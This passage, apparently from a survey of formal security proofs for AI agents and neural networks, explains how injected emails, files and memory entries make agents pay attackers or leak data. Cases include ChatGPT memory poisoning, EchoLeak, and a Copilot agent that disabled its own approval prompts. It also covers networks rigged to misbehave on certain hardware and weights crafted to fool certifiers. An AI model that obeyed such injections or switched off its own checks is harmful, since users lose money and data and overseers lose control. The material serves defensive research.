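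FIDES can accept restricted answers for the same reason that LLMbda can endorse a category. Garby and colleagues prefer an explicit endorsement operation because an auditor can find each use of it in the code. They credit FIDES with a noninterference theorem for one fixed loop, but their own theorem covers every program in the language, including programs that the model writes while the agent runs.

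### An interpreter that is also the subject of the proof

Most security proofs are about a mathematical model of a system, and the code people run may differ from that model. CaMeL's rules have no formal definition apart from the Python code that implements them, which makes flaws like the skipped branch hard to find.

Garby and colleagues wrote LLMbda's interpreter in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. The theorems are about the same Lean function that runs the agent and calls the model. A further theorem shows that if the model's replies follow the assumed distribution, the interpreter produces each result with exactly the probability given by the language's definition. As far as they know, no earlier software for running agents was itself the subject of machine-checked security theorems.

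The trusted computing base still includes Lean and the code that sends requests over the network. Developers must also label the data sources correctly and put checks at the sinks. The tools are part of the LLMbda program, so the experiments used a simulated bank account. Connecting the language to real external tools is future work.

### The banking test

To test LLMbda, Garby and colleagues wrote an agent called Randori. It first tries out its plan on invented data, with tools that have no effect, and corrects any errors. It then writes a final program, which runs once on the real data. The agent can therefore retry without learning from failures that involve secrets. The planner may include endorsements, but it must write them before it sees any real data.

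They ran three models on AgentDojo's banking suite, repeating each of the 144 pairs of tasks and injections three times. Randori resisted the attack in all but two of the 1,296 runs. Both failures involved GPT-5.2 and the same pair. The user asked the agent to pay a bill described in a file, and the attacker replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The planner had endorsed the payment details, so the money went to the attacker. Without endorsement, Randori blocked this attack but could not do the legitimate task. CaMeL's developers encountered the same attack and placed it outside their threat model.

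The labels were tested less than the total of 1,296 runs suggests. In 97 of the 144 pairs, the attack needed a tool that the user's task did not, so a fixed plan would normally be enough to stop it. The other 47 pairs account for 423 runs, including both failures. All the attacks came from the benchmark, and none was adapted to Randori.

When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL without its policies, a fixed plan failed twice in the supposedly easy cases. The user had asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file. The planner wrote a program that could call any of the tools, depending on what the file said, so the attacker could choose the action without changing the plan. With its policies on, CaMeL resisted every attack in the runs that finished.

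The table shows the share of banking tasks completed without an attack, for the two models they tested on both systems:

| Model | Randori | CaMeL without policies | CaMeL with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% | 70.8% | 37.5% |

Randori did about as well as CaMeL without policies and much better than CaMeL with them. The comparison favours Randori, because its policies are less strict than CaMeL's and its planner can endorse data. When Garby and colleagues removed endorsement, Randori's result with MiMo-v2.5 fell to 54.2%. There were only 16 different tasks, so the margins of error are around 20 percentage points. Garby and colleagues cite a similar fall in utility for TypeGuard, another system that enforces information-flow policies. It completed 15 of the 21 Slack tasks with its policies off and 8 with them on. Much of the loss probably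 comes from tasks that cannot be done without letting untrusted data determine a consequential action.

### Agents with a persistent memory

An injection stored in an agent's long-term memory can take effect in a later session, when the label marking it as untrusted may be gone. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) extends labels to stored data. As in the dual-LLM pattern, a quarantined model searches the untrusted part of the memory, and the protected model that chooses the tools receives only a reference to the results. Before releasing the contents, a gate shows the user the exact value and its source, and the user accepts or rejects it.

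Suppose Alice's assistant saved an email that contains false bank details for her landlord. A month later, she asks it to pay the rent. The protected model can pass the payment tool a reference to the saved details, but the payment cannot go ahead until Alice has seen and confirmed the account number.

Jiang and colleagues prove two theorems, whose core for a single user they checked in Lean. The first, action integrity, says that every argument that reaches a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or a value the user confirmed for that tool. The second, reasoning integrity, compares two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂, with the same user input and the same random choices but different untrusted data:

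DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) ⟹ Beh(ρ₁) = Beh(ρ₂).

DT is the complete record of what the gate displayed and what the user decided, and Beh is everything the protected model did. An attacker can therefore affect the agent's behaviour only by changing something that appears in that record. This property is noninterference with an exception for what the user sees, and it holds across any number of sessions.

Both theorems assume that labels reflect the true source of the data, that stored entries cannot change and that the gate displays them faithfully. The first also assumes that accepting a value really authorises it. A confirmation applies to a value and a tool, and is not limited to a particular task or time. If Alice confirms an address for one email, the assistant may later send a different email there without asking again.

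A language model can operate the gate instead of the user. The theorems still hold, but the quality of each decision then depends on the model. On Trojan Hippo, a benchmark of dormant memory attacks, Jiang and colleagues saw no successful attacks when the agent itself or small verifier models made these decisions. They also let users share memory entries that enough others have confirmed, though the Lean proofs do not cover sharing. In tests with up to 90 agents, no directly injected entry received enough confirmations to be shared.

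## Comparing an agent with one that ignores injected instructions

Suppose Alice authorises her assistant to send her free hours to anyone who emails a meeting request. An attacker can email a request and receive a reply that depends on Alice's private calendar. The assistant therefore violates noninterference even if its language model never obeys an injection. Alice could make an exception for free hours, but somebody would have to write similar exceptions for every task.

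Dongol instead compares the assistant with a reference agent, which runs the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys instructions in untrusted content. The reference agent still reads that content as data, so it can recognise a meeting request. The assistant is "relatively secure" if the reference agent also has every leak the assistant has.

### The calendar and the reset code

Suppose the attacker's email instructs the assistant to send Alice's calendar, and the model obeys. The attacker learns Alice's free hours, but a genuine meeting request would also have revealed them. The assistant is therefore relatively secure against this injection, even though Alice never authorised it to send the calendar.

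Now suppose the assistant also holds a password reset code from another task, and the injection tells it to include the code. No email could make the reference agent send the code, so the assistant is insecure.

To state this exactly, write O for the assistant under its monitor and V for the reference agent under the same monitor. For a run τ, Sec(τ) lists the secrets that the plan reads, Act(τ) lists the untrusted content that the attacker supplies, and Obs(τ) lists what the attacker sees. Two runs form a leak if the attacker supplies the same content in both but sees different results:

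leak(τ₁, τ₂) means Act(τ₁) = Act(τ₂) and Obs(τ₁) ≠ Obs(τ₂).

The assistant is relatively secure if, for all runs τ₁ and τ₂ of O,

leak(τ₁, τ₂) ⟹ V has runs ρ₁ and ρ₂ with leak(ρ₁, ρ₂), Sec(ρ₁) = Sec(τ₁) and Sec(ρ₂) = Sec(τ₂).

The run ρ₁ must also start with the same memory and trusted inputs as τ₁, and ρ₂ with those of τ₂. But the attacker's content may differ between O and V, which is why the injected meeting request can be excused by comparison with a genuine one.

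The definition can count an agent as relatively secure even when an injection makes a secret much easier to learn. Suppose an assistant tells anyone who emails it a four-digit number whether that number matches Alice's code, and an injection makes it send the whole code. The assistant still counts as relatively secure because, for any two codes, such as 1234 and 5678, an attacker could tell them apart by sending 1234 to the reference agent. Without the injection, the attacker might need thousands of guesses to find the code. This assistant fails a stricter version that Dongol also defines, uniform relative security, in which the reference agent's input may depend on what the attacker sent but not on the secrets.

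### From processors to agents

The definition comes from research on processors. A modern processor often guesses which way a program will branch and starts executing that branch early. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results, but traces remain in the cache, a small, fast memory. The Spectre attacks recover secrets by timing access to the cache.

*Relative Security* (Dongol, Griffin and colleagues, 2024) compares a program on a processor that guesses with the same program on one that does not. In one example, the program reads the first entry of an array only if the user's input is below a limit N. If N is 2 and the attacker enters 3, a wrong guess can reveal the entry. This doesn't count as a new leak, because the attacker could have entered 1 and learned the same thing without guessing. If N is 0, only a wrong guess can reveal the entry, so the program is insecure.

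Programmers can use an instruction called a fence to stop the processor's guessing. *Relative Security* (Derrick, Dongol and colleagues, 2025) recommends placing fences as late as is safe, so that the processor can do more work early. For agents, a fence is a rule that takes tools away from the model, and delaying it is dangerous because the model may follow an injected instruction at any point after reading it.

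### Where the fence has to go

Suppose a plan reads an email and a secret, and also includes a "lock" step that removes the assistant's ability to send messages. The order of these steps determines what an injection can leak:

| Order of steps | What an injection can send |
|---|---|
| Read the email, read the secret, lock | The secret and anything already in memory |
| Read the email, lock, read the secret | Anything already in memory |
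| Lock, read the email, read the secret | Nothing |

The middle order can still leak data, even though the lock comes before the secret. The assistant may hold private data from an earlier session, and the model can send it after reading the email and before locking.

A monitor can also apply the fence automatically. Dongol's fence theorem says that an agent is relatively secure, whatever its plan, if it meets these conditions:

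- At the first untrusted read, the monitor revokes every tool that an injection could call.
- No trusted input restores any of those tools later.
- Each injection produces a single tool call, whose arguments may include any secret in the agent's memory.
- The model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance, so the timing does not depend on secrets or on the monitor's responses.
- The run eventually ends.
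- The attacker sees the content and order of messages, but not their timing or any refused calls. A difference in the number of messages does not count as a leak.

The deployment assumptions from the start of this report also apply.

The proof compares the assistant and the reference agent on the same inputs. When the assistant takes a step of its plan, the reference agent takes the same step and the monitor gives the same answer. When the model follows an injected instruction, the assistant must already have read untrusted content, so the monitor has revoked the tool and denies the call, while the reference agent waits. The attacker sees the same messages from both agents, so the assistant cannot leak anything that the reference agent does not. The same argument proves the stricter, uniform version.

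Several of the theorem's conditions rule out attacks that would otherwise work. If a loop restores the send tool for each new task but keeps old emails in the model's context, an injection in one of those emails can make the model use the tool. Restoring the tool only in a fresh session prevents this. For a loop that never ends, the theorem also requires that the model cannot obey injections forever.

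An injection that runs a whole program is harder to stop. The program could replace the text of a planned reply with a secret without making any calls itself, and the plan would then send the secret. The theorem extends to such programs if the system discards any changes they make to the plan's memory and the fence also blocks their reads.

Dongol applies the theorem to a reported attack on ChatGPT's long-term memory. A web page made ChatGPT store an instruction that later caused it to leak the user's messages through image addresses. In the model of this attack, each new session restores the image tool and then loads the memory, which contains the attacker's instruction. Treating the memory as untrusted content prevents the leak, because loading it then revokes both the image tool and the tool that writes to the memory.

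The fence can remove tools that the task needs. Alice's meeting assistant has to send its reply after reading the email, so it would be useless if the monitor revoked the send tool.

### Approving a tool or an exact message

User approval lets an agent keep using a tool after reading untrusted content. Suppose the assistant reads an email, Alice approves a reply, and the assistant sends it. If her approval covers the next use of the send tool, whatever the message, the model can follow an injected instruction just after she approves and send her private data to the attacker instead. That message uses up the approval, so the assistant can't send her reply.

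Approving the exact message is safer because the monitor then blocks any injected message that differs from the approved reply. Dongol proves that an attacker who cannot time messages sees only the replies that Alice approved, provided the injections call only the send tool and the model does not follow them forever.

An attacker who can see when messages are sent may learn a little more. Suppose the injection tells the assistant to send Alice's private data. If the data differs from the approved reply, the monitor blocks the injected message and the reply goes out on schedule. If the two are identical, the injected message goes out one step earlier than the reply would have. The timing reveals whether the private data equals the reply. This is probably a minor leak unless the attacker can influence what Alice approves, and so test guesses one by one.

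These proofs treat Alice's approval as a trusted input, so they don't cover cases where she approves something harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. An injection makes the agent copy raw invoice rows into report.csv, and the agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The exact request looks harmless because the problem lies in how the agent made the file.

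They asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny such requests, half of them unsafe:

| What the volunteer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| The user's original restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| The same facts, organised around the action's combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% |

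Only 20 people used each version, and the difference between the last two could be due to chance. Still, approval was unreliable even when the prompt clearly showed the exact arguments. People may do even worse in ordinary use, where unsafe requests are rare and prompts are frequent.

Approval is nevertheless one of the most common safeguards. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found it in 15 of 21 commercial and open-source agent systems. The paper notes that one coding task can trigger dozens of approval prompts, and that users who avoid them by choosing "always allow" widen what the agent may do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that the coding agents Copilot CLI and Codex offer both one-off approvals and permission for a session or longer. Session-wide permission for a tool is even weaker than the single-use tool approval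 that Dongol proved insecure, because injected instructions can make the agent use the tool repeatedly.

### What the 25 verdicts cover

Dongol's 25 example agents cover fences, approvals, limits on the number of calls, spotlighting and dual-LLM designs. Ten are secure, nine leak, and the security of the other six depends on further conditions, such as whether the attacker can see refused requests. Spotlighting, for example, is secure only if the model respects the markings, which the proof cannot establish.

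Eight of the ten secure verdicts cover only the attacks in the example, although the fence theorem extends two of these to many more attacks. For example, one agent is allowed to fetch only a newsletter's web address. It is secure against an injection that requests the newsletter and against one that requests the attacker's page. But another injection could request the newsletter if a secret is 0 and the attacker's page otherwise. An attacker who could see whether a request went out would learn whether the secret is 0.

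The Isabelle/HOL development contains the general theory, the fence theorem and all the case studies. Dongol produced the theorems and proofs with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and Isabelle checked every proof. The checking makes an error in the reasoning unlikely, but the definitions may still not match real agents.

### What the comparison leaves out

A monitor that denies every call is secure but useless. However, removing only one tool can make a secure agent insecure. Suppose the plan sends a secret to the attacker by design, and an injection leaks the same secret through a web request. The agent is relatively secure because the reference agent also reveals the secret. If the monitor revokes only the send tool, the reference agent no longer reveals the secret, but the real agent still leaks it through the web request and so is no longer relatively secure.

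The method needs a fixed plan, because otherwise the reference agent has nothing to run. This excludes agents whose model chooses each call after seeing the previous result. It also excludes tools whose answers depend on the query, such as a search engine that the attacker runs. The attacker could read private data in a query and use it to choose the reply.

The definition also does not cover harmful actions that leak no information, such as an unauthorised payment. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) defines a property called relative integrity to cover these. It requires that, if an attacker can influence what the agent does, the reference agent can produce the same sequence of trusted inputs and actions, though perhaps from different untrusted content.

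Suppose Alice asks her assistant to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. The injection "also pay Mallory £1000" violates relative integrity, because the reference agent makes only one payment. An injection that changes the payee to Mallory does not violate it, because an invoice naming Mallory would have had the same effect. Relative integrity therefore does not protect Alice from a false invoice.

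An agent can have either property without the other. In a reported attack on GitHub Copilot, a comment in a source file made the agent turn off its own approval prompts and run a command. This violated relative integrity but leaked nothing. In EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an email made the assistant put private data in an image address. The reference agent could have taken the same action, since an honest email could have contained the same address, but the injected instructions created a new leak.

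Some attacks succeed even against an agent that has both properties. Suppose a support assistant asks a quarantined model whether an email contains the customer's credential, and sends the order details if the answer is yes. An attacker writes "you have verified me", and the model accepts this for every customer. The reference agent would send the same details to a customer who gave the right credential, so the assistant has both properties. But no single email would make the reference agent release two customers' details. Dongol therefore defines relative robustness, which requires relative integrity and also that the same reference runs reproduce each leak together with its trusted inputs and actions. The support assistant fails this test, but comparing the credential in ordinary code fixes the problem.

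The table gives the verdicts for some of the examples. As before, many cover only the example's own attack.

| Design | Relative security | Relative integrity | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence at the first untrusted read | yes | yes | yes |
| Lock after the first untrusted read | no | no | no |
| Approval of the tool | no | no | no |
| Approval of the exact message | yes | yes | yes |
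| List of permitted web addresses | yes | no | no |
| Quarantined model without labels | no | yes | no |
| Quarantined model with labels | yes | yes | yes |
| Support assistant | yes | yes | no |

The labelled design passes partly because it blocks honest replies too.

The fence theorem also holds for relative integrity and relative robustness, but the agent still loses useful actions. In an AgentDojo banking task, a bill contains an injected instruction to also pay the attacker. Revoking the payment tool when the agent reads the bill stops the attack but also prevents the agent from paying the bill. Restricting payments to a list of Alice's usual payees lets the agent pay the bill and blocks payments to the attacker's account, though an injection could still make the agent pay a listed company twice.

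## Proving properties of the neural network itself

The proofs about Alice's assistant allow for the language model doing anything within the attacker's powers, because conventional code can block a harmful action. The car in the cross-wind has no such check on its steering. If its neural controller could give any command, some commands would take the car off the road, so the safety proof must rely on a property of the network itself.

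Once training has finished, a network is a fixed function f from inputs to outputs. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the usual form of the verification problem. For a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, prove that

x ∈ X ⟹ f(x) ∈ Y.

For the car's controller, X is a range of sensor readings and Y is a range of steering commands. For an image classifier, the usual property is robustness, where X contains every image within a small distance of a given image and Y contains every output that leads to the same label.

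### Interval bounds by hand

A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to show the main methods. Each neuron applies the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
y = h₁ − h₂ + 0.3

Suppose x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6, and we want to prove that y is always positive. The simplest method is to compute the smallest and largest possible values of each quantity in turn.

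| Quantity | Smallest value | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 | 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7 |
| h₂ | 0.9 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.3 | 1.1 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.7 |
| y | 0.3 − 0.7 + 0.3 = −0.1 | 0.7 − 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.7 |

These bounds are correct but too wide to prove that y is positive. For y to be −0.1, h₁ would have to be 0.3, which requires x₁ = 0.9, while h₂ would have to be 0.7, which requires x₁ = 1.1. Interval arithmetic does not detect this contradiction because it treats h₁ and h₂ as independent, although both depend on x₁. In a deep network this happens at every layer, and the bounds can soon become useless.

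### Linear relaxation

The remedy is to keep each quantity as a formula in the inputs for as long as possible. Both neurons here receive only positive numbers, so ReLU changes nothing, and

y = (x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 0.3 = 1.3 − 2x₂.

The x₁ terms cancel. Since x₂ is between 0.4 and 0.6, y is between 0.1 and 0.5. This is y's true range, and it proves the property. Some verifiers get the same cancellation with zonotopes, shapes that describe each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared variables. As *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) explains, a zonotope passes through a layer's weighted sums exactly, so precision is lost only at the ReLUs.

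The trouble starts when a ReLU's input can be positive or negative. Let x₁ range from 0.3 to 1.1 instead. Both neurons then receive inputs z between −0.3 and 0.7, and no single linear formula describes them. The verifier encloses ReLU between two straight lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ 0.7z + 0.21, for any α from 0 to 1.

The lower bound for y uses the lower line for h₁ and the upper line for h₂. The best choice of α is 0.7, which gives y ≥ 0.79 − 1.4x₂ and therefore y ≥ −0.05. Interval bounds would have given y ≥ −0.4. The true minimum is 0.1, so the relaxation comes close but does not prove the property.

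### Branch and bound

The verifier can now split the problem into two cases. If x₁ + x₂ − 1 is negative or zero, then h₂ = 0 and y is at least 0.3. If it is positive, then h₂ is exactly x₁ + x₂ − 1. Because h₁ is at least x₁ − x₂, y is then at least 1.3 − 2x₂, which is at least 0.1. y is positive in both cases, so one split completes the proof.

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true, and complete if it can prove every true property. Verifiers that use only intervals or linear relaxation are sound but not complete. Branch and bound makes a verifier complete for ReLU networks, because once the verifier has fixed the sign of every uncertain neuron, the network is linear in each remaining case and the verifier can find the exact minimum.

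Verification can require an enormous amount of computation. With 50 uncertain neurons, there may be 2⁵⁰ cases, or about a thousand trillion. Manino and colleagues note that the problem is NP-complete for the most popular kinds of network and property, so nobody expects a method that is fast in every case. Good verifiers use tight bounds to settle most cases early and graphics processors to handle many cases at once.

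### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network's internals. The software makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common answer. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the winning answer has probability p, then no change to the input smaller than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64.

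The formula comes from the worst case, in which all the noisy copies that get a different answer lie beyond a flat boundary. If 10% of copies lie beyond it, the boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from the input, a distance of 0.64. If an attacker moves the input less than that towards the boundary, the input stays on the near side, and more than half of the copies still get the original answer.

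Unlike a deterministic certificate, this one applies to the majority vote, not to the original network, so the product must run the network many times for each answer. The software must also estimate p from a sample. If the network gives the same answer on all of 1,000 noisy copies, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of about 1.23 for σ = 0.5. One certificate in a thousand may therefore be false, whereas a sound verifier's proof has no such chance of error. However, smoothing works for a network of any size or design, provided that the network still gives good answers on noisy inputs.

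### What verifiers can handle in 2026

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, runs verification tools on cloud machines of equal cost, with a time limit for each problem. A tool solves a problem by proving the property or finding an input that violates it. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 16 main benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 24 main benchmarks, with 3,373 problems in all.

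The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound. It solved 3,164 problems, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Almost a third of the problems came from one benchmark of tiny text classifiers, all of which it solved. On the rest, it solved 91%. The table shows its results on some of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Parameters in each network | Proved | Disproved | Share solved |
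|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 68 | 12 | 100% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 61.5% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 80% |
| VGG16 photographs | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 100% |

A network's size alone is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. VGG16 is large, but some of its problems let the attacker change only one pixel, so few neurons are uncertain. Vision transformers are much smaller, but they multiply computed quantities together, which is harder to bound than ReLU. The benchmark's designers had also removed the easiest transformer problems. No tool proved any of the 45 traffic-sign properties, and the tools solved problems in that set only by finding counterexamples.

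A high solved share doesn't mean that the networks are robust, or even accurate. Ladner and colleagues include six image classifiers that were trained to be easy to certify. One labels 83.5% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and for 66.0% a verifier can also prove that the label stays the same under any change of up to 2/255 of the brightness range in each pixel. When the network has to withstand changes of up to 8/255, those figures fall to 57.2% and 35.5%. Across all six networks, about 5% of 60,000 proof attempts timed out after 1,000 seconds.

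The verifier is part of the trusted computing base. The competition organisers penalised 94 of NeuralSAT's answers and 58 of nnenum's as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample, but only one of α,β-CROWN's. On most benchmarks, the organisers can catch a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, far more than the winner, but this result is hard to assess because the benchmark's designers had filtered out most problems with known counterexamples. The organisers also penalised ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks. In the longer term, they want tools to produce proofs that other software can check.

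That may become more pressing as AI writes the verifiers. Developers built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, and it solved 3,108 problems without a penalty.

### Certified defences for language models

Guo and colleagues found in 2025 that researchers had only begun to apply certified defences to language models. The first difficulty is deciding what counts as a small change to a text. One answer is to use embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model converts its tokens into. A verifier can treat these like the pixels of an image.

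*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies this idea to GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters. For changes to the embeddings within a radius of 0.002, the method certified the model's next token in 40% of 50 samples. These certificates are weaker than proofs because they depend on a safety factor of 2 that was chosen by experiment. A factor of 1.5 would have certified 54%, but the larger factor was needed to remove unsound results found in testing.

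Most points near a word's embedding don't correspond to any text, and replacing one word with another usually moves the embedding a long way. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) develops tighter bounds for transformers but concedes that certifying embeddings may have limited practical value for language.

The text benchmark in VNN-COMP, safeNLP, is meant to connect the verifier's numerical inputs to real sentences. Its designers generated variants of a sentence, converted them into embeddings and drew the smallest box that contains them. The verifier must prove that a small classifier gives every point in the box the same label. The winner proved this for 418 boxes and disproved it for 662. The proofs cover a classifier with about 4,000 parameters but not the much larger model that produces the embeddings, so a new paraphrase could fall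 outside the box.

Another approach measures changes to the input by the number of words or tokens edited, and applies randomised smoothing. *CluCERT* (2025) masks some words at random and replaces them with words of similar meaning, while *AdaptDel* (2025) deletes parts of the input at random. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) has a model classify random subsets of a prompt's tokens as safe or harmful, then takes a vote.

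Suppose a filter classifies random subsets of 10 tokens from a 100-token prompt and takes a majority vote, and 95% of the subsets are classified as "harmful". If an attacker replaces 5 tokens, 58% of the subsets contain none of the replacements and keep their verdicts. At worst, the other 42% all switch to "safe", which leaves at least 53% for "harmful". With 6 replacements, the guaranteed share falls to 47%, which is no longer a majority, so the certificate covers up to 5 replacements. With 50 replacements, fewer than one subset in a thousand contains none of them, and the vote guarantees nothing.

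An injected paragraph easily contains 50 tokens. Larger radii would not solve a more basic problem, which is that these certificates compare an altered text with an original on which the system gives the right answer. When an attacker emails Alice directly, the attacker has written the whole message, so no clean original exists. If the filter wrongly classifies that email as safe, a certificate would only show that it also misclassifies similar emails.

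Some certificates also depend on assumptions about the attack. SmoothLLM, the first jailbreak defence with a formal certificate, randomly changes characters in a prompt and combines the model's responses. Its guarantee assumes that an attack always fails once k or more characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) tested two kinds of attack and found that their success rate fell exponentially as more characters changed, rather than dropping straight to zero. It replaces the assumption with one that allows a small chance of success, estimated from known attacks. An attacker can still write a prompt that better withstands such changes, and *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) points out that certified defences became possible because automated attacks tend to be compact and fragile.

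*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) identifies scale and specification as obstacles for large models, as Guo and colleagues did. It recommends focusing proofs on components and interfaces whose correct behaviour people can specify.

### Proofs about real numbers, networks in floating point

Most of these proofs treat a network's calculations as exact, but computers use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation. Manino and colleagues give the example of SoftSign, the function x / (1 + |x|), which never decreases as x grows. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, its value falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003. A proof that relies on SoftSign never decreasing would therefore be wrong for the program, even though it is correct for the mathematical network.

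The order of operations matters too. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 from left to right, because the 1 disappears in rounding. If the computer subtracts first, the answer is 1. Programs often leave this order to the hardware, which may vary it to run additions in parallel.

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) turned this into an attack. They took a classifier of handwritten digits and added neurons that compute sums like the one above and use the result to detect which environment the network is running in. The network labelled 98.11% of test images correctly in some environments and 0.11% in others. For one of these networks on a graphics processor, switching from batches of ten images to single images was enough to trigger the bad behaviour.

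All ten configurations of well-known verifiers tested on the altered networks missed the change that depended on numerical precision and the hardest of the changes that depended on the order of addition. Verifying the network in exact arithmetic would not help, because the network is safe when computed exactly.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, shows that even a certifier with a machine-checked proof can issue false certificates. The certifier uses a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the winning label's lead over another label can change. If the lead is m, no change to the input of size ε can overturn it as long as

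m > L · ε.

For example, if m is 2 and L is 5, the label is safe against any change smaller than 0.4. The check takes milliseconds, and researchers have applied it to models with billions of parameters. It also overestimates the network's sensitivity, so one might hope the overestimate is large enough to absorb the rounding errors.

For ordinary networks, a robustness proof that assumes exact arithmetic nearly holds in floating point. Murray found false certificates only for input changes between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are far too small to matter, and none for test images at the usual radii. The result changed when he assumed that an attacker had supplied the weights. He added a million to the output of every neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and had the next layer subtract it again. The addition and subtraction cancel almost perfectly in exact arithmetic,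 but in floating point they leave rounding errors about a million times larger than before.

The altered network was still 98.33% accurate, and the certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. Murray found real counterexamples for 24 of the approved images. For a similar network trained on CIFAR-10, he refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%. His search may have missed others. The gap therefore matters most to someone who downloads a network from a stranger and relies on a verifier to decide whether it is safe.

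Murray's reply is to demand a larger lead. His certifier approves an input only if m exceeds L · ε plus a bound on the rounding errors, both at that input and everywhere within ε of it. It rejected every certificate that he had refuted. The table shows the share of test images for which the network's label is correct and certified:

| Dataset | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | Rounding included, with extra measurements |
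|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

The extra measurements come from running the network at higher precision before deployment. GPUPoly, an older verifier that also accounts for rounding, certifies almost nothing in its 32-bit mode on four of the five networks that Murray used for comparison.

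Murray proved his theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the certifier that people would run is a separate Python program that has not been proved correct. The theory also assumes standard rounding, which some hardware does not follow. The certifier approves no inputs in 16-bit arithmetic, which is a serious limit because specialised AI hardware often uses 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers.

Another option is to control how the network runs. Szász and colleagues note that if the order, precision and rounding of every operation are fixed, a verifier can follow the same steps to obtain sound bounds. Fixed-point arithmetic, whose numbers are evenly spaced, also makes rounding errors easier to bound. Both options require the developer to know and control the deployment environment in detail, which is more realistic for a brake controller than for a cloud service.

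One could instead verify the program code that implements the network. Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers on 912 such tasks, with networks of up to 170,000 parameters. On average the tools gave the right answer for 11% of the tasks and a wrong one for 3%, and they couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time.

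## Combining a proof about the network with a proof about the software

Proving that a car stays on the road takes more than a proved bound on its network's steering commands. The proof must also account for how the software applies each command, how the car moves and how the wind affects it. Proof assistants handle this kind of reasoning well, as long as it doesn't involve the network's weights.

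### Splitting the proof in two

Daggitt and colleagues write the whole system as W(S(N)), where N is the network, S is the software that calls it, and W is a model of the physical world. To prove a safety property Φ of the system, they look for a property ψ of the network alone and prove two statements:

ψ(N)

for every function f, ψ(f) ⟹ Φ(W(S(f)))

A neural solver, such as one of the verifiers in the previous section, proves the first statement, and a person proves the second in a proof assistant. The second statement doesn't mention N, so developers who retrain the network need to repeat only the first proof. The hard part is finding a ψ that is strong enough to keep the system safe but weak enough for a trained network to satisfy.

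Combining the two proofs is a form of assume-guarantee reasoning, which software engineers used long before they applied it to neural networks. If one component is safe when a second behaves in a certain way, and the second does behave that way, the two are safe together. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) proposed this approach for vehicles with neural networks in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*. In their example, a car must stop within three seconds when a traffic light turns red. One contract requires the brakes to stop the car within three seconds whenever the network reports a red light. The other should require the network to report red whenever the light is red, but nobody knows how to define "an image of a red light" in terms of pixels.

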